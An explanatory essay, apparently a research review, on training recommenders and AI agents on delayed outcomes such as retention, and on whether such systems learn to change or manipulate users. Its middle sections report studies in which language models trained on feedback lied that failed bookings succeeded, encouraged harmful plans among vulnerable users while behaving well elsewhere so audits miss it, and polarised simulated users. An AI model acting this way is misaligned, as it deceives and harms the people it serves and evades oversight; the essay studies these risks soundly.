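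Training on a surrogate is riskier than using it to evaluate a test, because training favours any action that raises the surrogate. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60 days. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, 7-day activity rises, but the past relationship gives no reason to expect 60-day activity to rise too.

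### How Google measured ad blindness

Google changed what its search engine optimises because of a long-term effect on users. People who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general, which Google calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured it.

If one group of users sees more adverts than another for three months, the groups' click rates will differ, mainly because they are looking at different pages. Changed habits account for only a small part of the difference, which makes their effect hard to detect. Google solved this by showing both groups the same adverts after the three months. Any remaining difference in clicks must then come from what people had seen before.

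This gives no result until the end, so the team added a second comparison. Each day it showed the extra adverts, for that day only, to a new random set of users who normally saw the ordinary page. These users and the long-exposed group saw the same kind of page, so any difference in their click rates showed how far the long-exposed group's habits had already changed. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve.

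Hohnhold and colleagues then built a model that predicts the change in habits from the quality of the adverts. Each study usually took about three months and supplied one data point, so the team had only "extremely small data" to work with. It used what it had learned to write a long-term objective for the advertising system. Google also changed its advertising auction in 2011, and over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. The cut had good results for both users and the business, though short tests might well have favoured more adverts.

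Evaluation can run for much longer than three months. Platforms often measure the combined effect of many changes by keeping a holdout group, a set of users who don't get those changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses such a group at Facebook as a nine-year experiment on adverts. But a result that takes nine years is too slow for training a recommender that updates daily.

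### Retention as a reward

Kuaishou has trained a policy directly on whether people come back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a policy that sets the weights in the usual scoring formula. Each time someone asks for more videos, it picks eight numbers between 0 and 4, one for each predicted behaviour, such as watching, liking or commenting. The system then shows the six videos with the highest scores. When the person leaves and later opens the app again, the time away counts as a cost. Training tries to minimise

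Σᵢ γ^(i−1) T(sᵢ)

where T(sᵢ) is the time between the end of session i and the start of the next. With γ at 0.95, an absence 14 sessions further on counts about half as much as the next one. That is a few days ahead for someone who opens the app several times a day, and two weeks for someone who opens it once.

The policy learns from a forecast, so it can update without a two-week wait. A second network, the *critic*, uses the person's current situation to estimate the total time they will spend away in future. Each time the person returns, training moves the critic's earlier estimate towards the actual absence plus its new estimate of the time away still to come.

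Returns are a noisy signal, since holidays and news events affect them too, and very active users come back quickly whatever they see. Cai and colleagues divide the length of each absence by its predicted length, so that the policy isn't penalised when an occasional visitor stays away for two days as usual. They also train separate policies for very active and less active users. Because returns are sparse, they add a second reward for watch time and interactions, so the training objective is a mixture of retention and ordinary engagement.

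In a live test against an older method of tuning the weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after 100 days, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the benefit. The paper doesn't explain the late jump. Kuaishou fully launched the system, which shows that a platform can train on outcomes that take hours or days to arrive.

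A later Kuaishou system tries to optimise over a longer period by tracking the relationship between each viewer and creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a history in which the viewer may click on a video, watch properly, follow the creator and eventually send a paid gift, with each event earning a reward of 1. Gifts follow only about 0.01% of recommendations, so the model uses the more common events to help it learn about the rare ones.

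The same viewer and creator may not meet again for weeks, and Kuaishou can't store the full history of every pair. When its engineers tried to link each meeting to the previous one, they succeeded only 47% of the time. They therefore trained a network to predict the pair's situation at their next meeting. The model can then learn from a first meeting without waiting to see whether there is a second.

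Predictions get less reliable the further ahead the model looks. Li and colleagues prove that the error in the model's estimate of long-term value is at most

Lε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest error in predicting the next situation and L measures how sharply rewards change between situations. If γ is 0.9, the bound is 100 times Lε. If γ is 0.99, so that the model looks about ten times as far ahead, the bound is 10,000 times Lε. This is a worst case, but it shows why a designer can't lengthen the horizon for free by substituting predictions for data.

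The system did best where the rewards were closest to what the company wanted. On the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's sister app, revenue rose by 38.64%, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%. Without the predicted situations, the gain was 15.21%. On Kuaishou's short-video feed, where the engineers used the model's estimate of long-term watch time, weekly retention rose by only 0.021%. That is almost exactly the effect in the earlier calculation, and Kuaishou could detect it because it gave the new system to a fifth of its users.

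### Pinterest's early signs of a return

Pinterest has mostly avoided reinforcement learning for retention and instead looks for early behaviour that precedes retention. Its users save images to personal boards and often go back to them. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) added to the ranking model a prediction of whether a person will save an image and then return to it. A return counts if the person taps the saved image within six days, or just scrolls past it on the same day.

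This partly solves the credit assignment problem, because a return to a saved ramen recipe is clearly connected to the recommendation that led to it, while a return to the app in general could have many causes. But the horizon is shorter than it looks, because most of the positive examples arrive within a day. Same-day views amount to about 26% of saves, while taps over the whole period amount to only 9%, and about half of those also happen on the first day.

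People who go back to a saved image sooner are also more active over the next month. Jiang and colleagues point out that this may be because active people do everything sooner. The A/B test provides better evidence. It had about 12 million people in each group, and the new prediction raised the number of active users by 0.10%.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, searched more widely for early signs. They studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the past two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of the group made that change. People who saved images or explored a topic in depth were more likely to make it. Those who browsed broadly but shallowly also seemed more likely to, but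 proved less likely once the engineers allowed for how much each person had seen.

Pinterest then rewarded recommendations that led to saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, giving less credit the later these actions came. This raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. Another reward penalised images that people opened and abandoned within a second. The first version improved the home feed's overall figures, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were getting worse among less active users. Half a second was a better cutoff for them, and after the engineers changed it, the trends were positive for both more and less active users.

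The first launch is a small example of how training on a reward that arrives in a second can cause harm that takes weeks to appear. Pinterest found the problem because it measured effects over a longer period than its training reward covered, and looked separately at the people most likely to leave. The next table lists the training and measurement horizons for each system.

| System | When the training reward arrives | Retention measure in the live test | Length of test |
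|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time until return | Hours to days | Daily users, next-day and seven-day retention | Over 100 days |
| Kuaishou, viewers and creators | At each meeting, with later value predicted | Weekly retention | About two months |
| Pinterest, returns to saved images | Same day to six days | Active users | Two months |
| Pinterest, later events in a session | Same day | Daily, weekly and monthly users | Three to four weeks |

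In every case, evaluation covers effects weeks or months ahead, while the measured rewards arrive within about a week. Ngo expected this kind of gap, but evaluation also influences which version is kept, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Whether future agents face the same limits

Many AI safety researchers expect the resources needed for training to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. If a system needs a million examples, tasks of one minute add up to about two years of experience, while tasks of one month add up to over 80,000 years. On this view, AI will be slow to master work whose results take months to appear.

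Platforms reduce the time needed to gather experience by learning from many people at once. An app with 400 million weekly users collects 400 million weeks of experience every week, and those people would have been using it anyway. A company with millions of customers for its AI agent could do the same, but it would still have to wait a month for the first result that takes a month to appear.

In her 2022 post *Without specific countermeasures*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines developers using human feedback to train one powerful network on many kinds of task, from programming to forecasting. A commenter on the post proposed a way to train on long-term results without pausing to wait for them. The developer rewards each piece of work immediately, based on a best guess of its value, then corrects the reward as more information comes in. A coding agent might receive a full reward after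 an hour because its program passes the tests, then lose it two months later when the program corrupts a customer's records. Training can continue in the meantime, and it still selects the agent for results months away. Another commenter worried that such an agent might come to care about outcomes that far ahead.

The critic in Kuaishou's retention system makes an estimate immediately, then corrects it over days as people return to the app. Pinterest records over a week when people return to images they saved, then trains on those records. Neither company describes changing the reward for a particular recommendation months later.

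Correcting rewards later lets a platform train without waiting for long-term outcomes, though the corrections are noisy. If someone leaves Kuaishou after three months, the company can lower the reward for thousands of past recommendations, but it still doesn't know which ones mattered. The effects of an agent's work may be easier to trace. Programmers keep a record of every change to their code, so they can often link a bug that appears in June to an edit made in April.

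Changes to an agent may also have much larger effects than changes to a feed. Suppose users eventually undo 10% of an agent's completed tasks, and a better version would cut that to 8%. By the sample-size rule, detecting the improvement takes 16 × 0.09 / 0.02², or 3,600 tasks per group, compared with 21 million users for the retention example. Retention is hard to optimise partly because one change to a feed barely affects it. Optimising over two months may not be as hard when each action has a large, traceable result.

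At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer's longer tasks to be rarer but "crisper". Each piece of feedback should be less noisy, but there would be less of it, and live training already needs large batches to make progress. Delayed feedback also conflicts with Cursor's preference for on-policy data. If the company kept releasing a new version every five hours and feedback took a day, it would release four or five newer versions before receiving feedback on the one that did the work.

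Credit assignment within each task also gets harder. Cursor reports that a single practice task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad tool call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, its engineers inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, then trained the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. This corrects the specific mistake, but the hint is based on the developers' view of good work rather than a measured consequence. Cursor's method for longer tasks therefore includes some of the step-by-step supervision that Ought recommended.

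Some researchers doubt that long tasks need slow feedback, because most such tasks offer early signs of success to anyone who knows what to look for. Pinterest's engineers searched for such signs and found some that worked, which gives this view modest support. But the model they used to find them was a weak predictor. Given one person who went on to become active and one who didn't, it would pick the right one only 65% to 70% of the time.

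Kuaishou's recommender had to learn what brings people back by observing when its own users returned. A language model has already been trained on text about businesses that failed, friendships that lasted and software that became impossible to maintain, so it can make reasonable predictions about consequences years away. A small amount of training on long-term results might therefore be enough to make it pursue them, even if learning what leads to them from scratch would take far too long.

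## Whether systems trained on users learn to change them

A system that learns from what people do can raise its reward by getting better at giving them what they already want, or by changing them so that they click more, become easier to predict or find the product harder to give up. If their later behaviour counts towards the reward, training favours changing people whenever that earns more reward than giving them what they already want. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it.

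*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A recommender can do this by changing people's interests or by changing who uses the service, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hardest to predict. Some such changes are welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers crash less often. The worry is about changes that people would not have chosen and that happen because they raise the metric the algorithm is optimising.

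### A feed with two recommendations

Suppose a feed shows each viewer two clips in a row and gets a reward of 1 for each click. A typical viewer clicks on cookery clips 40% of the time and on clips of people arguing 30% of the time. But seeing one argument clip makes the viewer like them more, which raises the chance of a click on the next one to 60%.

A learner that counts only the next click compares 0.4 with 0.3 and shows cookery both times, for an average of 0.8 clicks. A learner that counts both clicks finds that two arguments bring 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. It gives up 0.1 clicks now to gain 0.2 later. If the second click counts for γ times as much as the first, arguments win when

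0.3 + 0.6γ > 0.4 + 0.4γ

which is true whenever γ is above 0.5.

These numbers don't show whether the change is bad for the viewer. They would be the same if the second type of clip were a beginner's chess lesson and the feed had helped the viewer find a hobby.

The short-sighted learner can also do harm. If it shows someone an argument while exploring, that person's click rate rises to 60%, and the learner will show them arguments from then on. It can reinforce a change that has already happened, but its training doesn't reward it for causing one.

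### How selection brings the incentive back

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when a behaviour would raise a system's performance but the training method doesn't lead the system to learn it. Rewarding a system only for the next click hides the incentive to change people. Their experiments show that this incentive can reappear even when the reward stays the same.

In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round but adds a full point in the next, so it earns more points in the long run. Learners that trained only on the current round defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many such learners side by side, and at regular intervals a second program replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but those that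 happened to cooperate scored better, so the second program copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating.

A platform that retrains its feed and keeps the winners of A/B tests can select for behaviour that raises clicks over weeks, even if it trains each version only on the next click. Suppose it tests ten such versions, and one happens to show more arguments early on. If that version's users click more over two weeks, the company launches it. This selection is probably much weaker than training directly on two weeks of clicks, and it works only if some version first develops the behaviour by chance.

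The incentive can return without any selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. They set it to count only the current round, yet in three of five runs it went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its previous action, cooperation often followed cooperation and defection often followed defection. The learner therefore credited cooperating with a point earned in the round before, which made cooperating look better than it was.

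They also simulated a news site whose recommender is trained only to predict clicks. The simulation assumes that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, and that visitors who like the top article come back more often. When training included selection among 20 recommenders, predictions improved sooner, but people's interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only when the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time, so a test on a weak system could miss it.

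As a remedy, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This brought cooperation in the game close to the level without selection, but it didn't work well on the news site. A real platform could try this by reassigning users to a different version every day, but it could then no longer measure long-term effects. The app store in Rashid and Yoganarasimhan's study kept people in fixed groups for that reason.

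### Simulated users who can be moved

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a strategy by itself. The recommender offers each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people.

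A recommender that shows this user only left-wing articles can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, and they are enough to raise the user's click rate to the maximum, it can expect about 0.7 clicks from those seven and 17 from the remaining 23, or about 18 in total.

When Q-learning also counted later clicks, it found the strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it recommended left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave only centrist articles to the centrist, whom this method couldn't polarise. The strategy also carried over to four users who hadn't appeared in training.

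The polarising strategy earned surprisingly little reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to the source with the best record, did about as well. Yet repeated training runs produced the same polarising strategy. A company therefore can't assume that its system will avoid polarising users just because a gentler policy would earn similar rewards.

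In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a company could predict how a recommender system would change users' preferences before deploying it, and train the system to avoid those changes. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten recommendations each, and used it to forecast how people's preferences would change under an untried policy.

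To judge a policy, they score its recommendations by the preferences the user has under that policy, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A policy that overwrites people's tastes does well on the first score and badly on the other two. They train the penalised policy on all three scores, weighted equally.

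| Policy trained on | Preferences under the policy (engagement) | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training on long-term engagement produced the most engagement, but with items that had about zero value judged by the users' original tastes. The policy that counted only the next choice pushed users in the same direction, but less far.

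The penalty worked, but it cut engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform seems unlikely to accept it voluntarily. The forecasts also overestimated the policy that most needed checking. When the researchers trained an unpenalised policy on the network's predictions, the network predicted that the policy would total 7.17 across the three scores, but the true total was 3.36. The network still ranked the penalised policy well ahead.

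### Language models and the users open to manipulation

A conversation may reveal who is easily led, so a chatbot can sometimes benefit from people's weaknesses without changing them first. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round, the updated model held new conversations and trained on the new ratings.

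Some simulated users wanted approval for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. In another task, the model had to book tickets with software that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

A third task resembles the feed with two recommendations. A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, and gives better ratings later in the conversation if they try it and enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

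They then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having 98% of users reward sensible advice. The other 2% rewarded encouragement, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

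Safeguards only partly helped. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

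Most of this didn't require a long horizon. The rewards came within one or two turns, and experiments with up to ten turns were unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. So a short horizon protects people less from a chatbot that exploits weaknesses they already have than from a feed that must first change their tastes.

Real users sometimes reward behaviour of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searches user feedback on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for conversations that could disempower people in ways they would regret. These were a small share, but users gave a thumbs-up at an above-average rate to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Training on those ratings would encourage more of the same behaviour, as it may have done in the GPT-4o update. The paper acknowledges that people may simply like to defer to an assistant.

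El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Llama's sales pitches won about 6 percentage points more often against the original model's, and the share containing misrepresentations rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. The largest increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, but the other model's posts became more accurate. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases. The training on simulated customers therefore worked on humans too, though this doesn't show that the deception won them over.

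### Whether real people move so easily

In all these simulations, a researcher or a language model set how easily the users would change. Real people may resist, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their own preferences. The experiments with real feeds found effects on political attitudes ranging from none to small but lasting.

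Most deployed recommenders also give little or no weight to users' later behaviour. Kuaishou's policy for return visits does count it, so training can in principle reward the policy for changing users. But the policy can only adjust eight weights in a scoring formula, which gives it far fewer ways to influence a person than a chatbot has.

Chatbots are persuasive when persuasion is their goal. In experiments covering 18,978 conversations, AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). Tadepalli (2026) replies in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of this power outside such studies.

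*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert and open persuasion by a chatbot. The researchers built the chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

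Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month. The 1-point effect is not statistically significant by itself.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage the subject. But this explains only part of why the effect was small. After adjusting for the users the argument never reached, the estimated effect on the rest was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them as those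 with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Passing remarks are probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

This is the best evidence that the simulations make people too easy to influence. But it doesn't test what happens when a system learns from its users, because this chatbot followed a fixed instruction and didn't learn which remarks worked, or on whom. A system trained on return visits would also have no incentive to change people's views on basic income. It would get more return visits by changing how much people rely on it, and it could try to do that in every conversation.

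Participants with the covert version were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. This suggests that training on return visits should discourage persuasion that people notice and dislike, but not flattery that they enjoy.

### What a measurement would need

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The developers of the deployments described so far report clicks, watch time and return visits. They don't report whether training on later behaviour made a system change its users more than a version trained only on immediate responses would have.

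Google's work on ads blindness is the closest example. Google measured a change in users' habits and then deliberately used it to make more money, though users probably benefited too.

A platform could also use Google's method to test for steering. It could randomly assign people to a feed trained on the next click or to one trained on later behaviour, keep them there for several months, then give both groups the same feed and compare what they click on. Surveys before and after would cover changes that clicks don't reveal, such as changes in political opinions or reliance on a chatbot.

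The comparison between the two feeds follows from Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, under which a recommender exploits its influence on users if its choices differ from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations did not change people's preferences. Nobody can build that world, but a feed trained only on the next click is a practical approximation of the recommender it would produce. The comparison would understate exploitation to the extent that A/B tests had already selected both feeds for their long-term effects.

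Averages could also hide the harm. Suppose the training changes 2% of users by half a standard deviation and nobody else. The average change is 0.01 standard deviations, and by the sample-size rule for A/B tests, detecting it takes 160,000 people per group. If researchers could identify the vulnerable 2% in advance, they would need only 64 per group. A large platform could run the larger test, but an outside researcher probably couldn't.

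For chatbots, researchers can examine the replies as well as the users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well they work, in experiments in the United States, Britain and India. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for slanted answers, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in its replies. But the model that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved only with users who seemed easily influenced. An audit would catch that only if the prompts included the personal histories of such users.

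A company would then have to decide how much influence is too much. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's preferences under a system with those they would have had under a baseline policy, and capping both the total difference and the change in any single step. The result depends on the baseline, and the paper accepts that the right one varies with culture and stage of life. A cap based only on the size of a change also treats good and bad changes alike. Introducing someone to chess would count against the cap as much as drawing someone into watching arguments, so a platform would also have to ask people, some months later, whether they were glad of the change.

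## Where safety still prevents live trial and error

A company can let a feed learn from its viewers without asking anyone's permission. In public health, medicine and transport, a mistake can kill somebody, and whoever runs the system usually needs approval from a government, a regulator or an ethics board first. A few systems in these fields have still learned by live trial and error, mostly by choosing from a very short list of actions.

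### Choosing whom to test at the Greek border

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. Hamsa Bastani, Kimon Drakopoulos and colleagues built a bandit system called Eva to choose whom to test, and described it in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (2021). Eva ran at all 40 of the country's entry points from August to the start of November.

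Travellers filled in a form before they arrived, giving their age, sex and where they were coming from. Eva grouped them into types, such as men in their thirties from a particular region, and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each type. Every day it gave most of the tests to the types with the highest estimates and some to types with little data. Results took a day or two, so Eva also counted the tests still at the laboratory when it calculated how much more to explore. Otherwise it might have used a second day's tests to gather information that was already due from the first day's.

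Eva could only select travellers for a swab test. Each entry point had a fixed number of tests, and people set the rules for what happened after a positive result. Nobody approved the individual selections, but when Eva's estimates suggested that everyone from a certain country should need a negative test before travelling, government advisers and officials decided whether to require one.

The team estimates that Eva found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have with the same number of tests, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published figures, such as cases per head. The team couldn't repeat the summer with random tests, so it calculated the 1.85 figure by inverse propensity scoring, which advertisers use to evaluate a new policy on data from past ad impressions.

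Exploration here could do more harm than losing a click. Suppose 1 in 100 travellers of the riskiest known type has the virus, and 1 in 500 of a type with little data. Moving 100 tests from the first type to the second finds 0.2 cases on average instead of 1, and each missed case may infect other people. But if an outbreak has just raised the second type's rate to 3 in 100, the same 100 tests find three cases on average and reveal the outbreak. Greece had no safe option to fall back on, because a policy that never explored would also have let infected people through. The argument that safety rules out exploration is strongest when the current way of doing things is harmless, which is not the case in an epidemic.

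Whether live trial and error is safe depends as much on the range of actions as on the emergency. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* (Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) examined whether bandits could feasibly help to find cases in a community, which is again a choice about where to send tests. Closing schools is a much bigger step, and researchers have used simulation to study it. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, a review of such work, describes a system that learned when to close schools in a simulated influenza pandemic across 379 British districts. In single districts, its policies came close to the best found by exhaustive search. But the search used the same simulation, so the comparison can't show whether real children and parents would behave as they do in the simulation.

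### Walking suggestions from HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks to people who wear an activity tracker. In the first trial, which Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues reported in 2019, the app randomly either sent or withheld a suggestion up to five times a day. Suggestions of any kind raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14% on average, and suggestions to walk by about 24%. The effect faded over the six-week trial.

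The next version learned while people used it. Peng Liao, Kristjan Greenewald and colleagues explain how in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2020). The algorithm uses Thompson sampling to decide whether to send a suggestion. Its reward is the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, and it updates every night. Because people tire of messages, it also tracks how many each person has received recently and uses this to estimate how much another would reduce later rewards. The app sends nothing when someone appears to be driving.

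The designers also kept the probability of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%, whatever the algorithm had learned. With five decisions a day, this gives an average of 0.5 to 4 suggestions a day. The upper limit protects each participant from constant messages. The constraint in conservative bandits protects individuals less, because it covers only the total across everyone. The lower limit keeps the records useful for evaluating other policies, because no single suggestion then counts more than ten times over.

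Participants in HeartSteps had agreed to take part in a study, and an ethics board had reviewed it. Facebook's users had neither protection in the experiment on their emotions. But the evidence that the HeartSteps algorithm's learning made people walk more is weak. Liao and colleagues tested their algorithm in a simulation built from the first trial's records. In *Did we personalize?*, Susobhan Ghosh and colleagues later pointed out that randomness in such an algorithm can make it seem to have adapted to someone when it hasn't, and they proposed a way to check.

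HeartSteps and Eva both pass the four tests for a counterexample. People acted, sensors or laboratories measured the result, and the policy changed without anyone approving each update. So a health setting doesn't by itself rule out live learning. But no single decision by either system could greatly affect anyone.

### Why cars learn mostly in simulation

A car can learn on a real road if somebody is ready to brake. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, a British company, trained a car by reinforcement learning on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They rewarded the car for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over, and it learned to follow its lane in about 20 minutes. On that road, a mistake only required the safety driver to brake briefly, but in traffic the driver may react too late to prevent a crash.

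Fatal crashes are also so rare that a developer can't quickly tell whether a new policy has made them more likely. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as American drivers, whose crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If r is the number of deaths per mile, and each death counts as a separate event, the chance of driving m miles without a death is e^(−rm). The developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

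m = ln(20)/r ≈ 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

and the cars must not kill anyone in all that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, put its total at nearly 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, but it drove those miles with many versions of its software. If it released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, no version would drive far enough to reveal a small rise in deaths.

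Waymo therefore does most of its trial and error in simulation. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes two loops. In one, Waymo trains the driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In the other, a program called the Critic finds poor driving in records of real trips. Waymo generates better behaviour for those situations, trains on it, tests the new version in the simulator and releases it only after a safety review. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes another simulator, which can generate scenes the cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado.

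For safety, Waymo tries risky manoeuvres in a simulator rather than with passengers, and each release must first pass a review. But Waymo still learns from real trips, which determine what the next version practises. That version's trips then produce new records.

### Drug treatment and the price of a control group

Bandit methods began as an idea for medicine. In 1933, William Thompson proposed the method now called Thompson sampling to reduce the number of patients who get the worse of two treatments. More than fifty years later, Robert Bartlett and colleagues used a related rule in a trial on newborn babies with failing lungs, testing ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood.

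The rule works like drawing balls from a bag that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for ordinary treatment. Doctors draw a ball, give the baby that treatment and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the baby lives, or for the other treatment if it dies. The first baby got ECMO and lived, and the second got ordinary treatment and died. That left three ECMO balls and one ordinary ball, so the third baby had a 75% chance of ECMO. In the end, all 11 babies who got ECMO lived, and the second baby was the only one who got ordinary treatment.

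The rule did what Thompson wanted for the babies in the trial, but it left only one baby in the control group, and many other doctors weren't convinced. Researchers in Britain later split 185 babies between the two treatments, and reported in 1996 that 30 of the 93 assigned to ECMO had died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to ordinary care. Had the second group died at the first group's rate, about 24 more babies would have lived. A news site that explores too little loses some clicks. Doctors who explore too little may stay unsure for a decade, but to settle the question they have to give some patients the worse treatment.

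Learning from old records avoids that choice, but the records can mislead. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a system called the AI Clinician on the records of about 17,000 American intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It chose among 25 combinations of fluids and drugs, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days, and it treated nobody while it learned. Its developers estimated that its choices were better than the doctors'. But doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so records can make a useful drug look deadly unless they include everything the doctor saw. Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2019) warn about this in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*.

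Regulators now allow more adaptation than before, as long as the developer plans it in advance. A 2025 draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree common standards, covers trials that change course in response to early results. Under the guideline, the rules for those changes should be in place before the trial begins. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future updates, including automatic ones, together with the tests that each update must pass. Live adaptation is therefore legal in both cases, but a developer can't let a program discover by itself which changes it may make to a patient's treatment.

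### AI agents and the live internet

General AI agents are not limited to a short list of actions. An agent that can browse, write code and run it may do things nobody thought to forbid. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have both restricted where such agents may use these abilities.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During research it relies mainly on containment and monitoring to prevent harm, because it doesn't think it can yet depend on *alignment* (a model behaving as its developers intend). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives OpenAI's reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models haven't finished their safety training, researchers may run them in much larger groups than customers do (10,000 agents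 in one mathematical project), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

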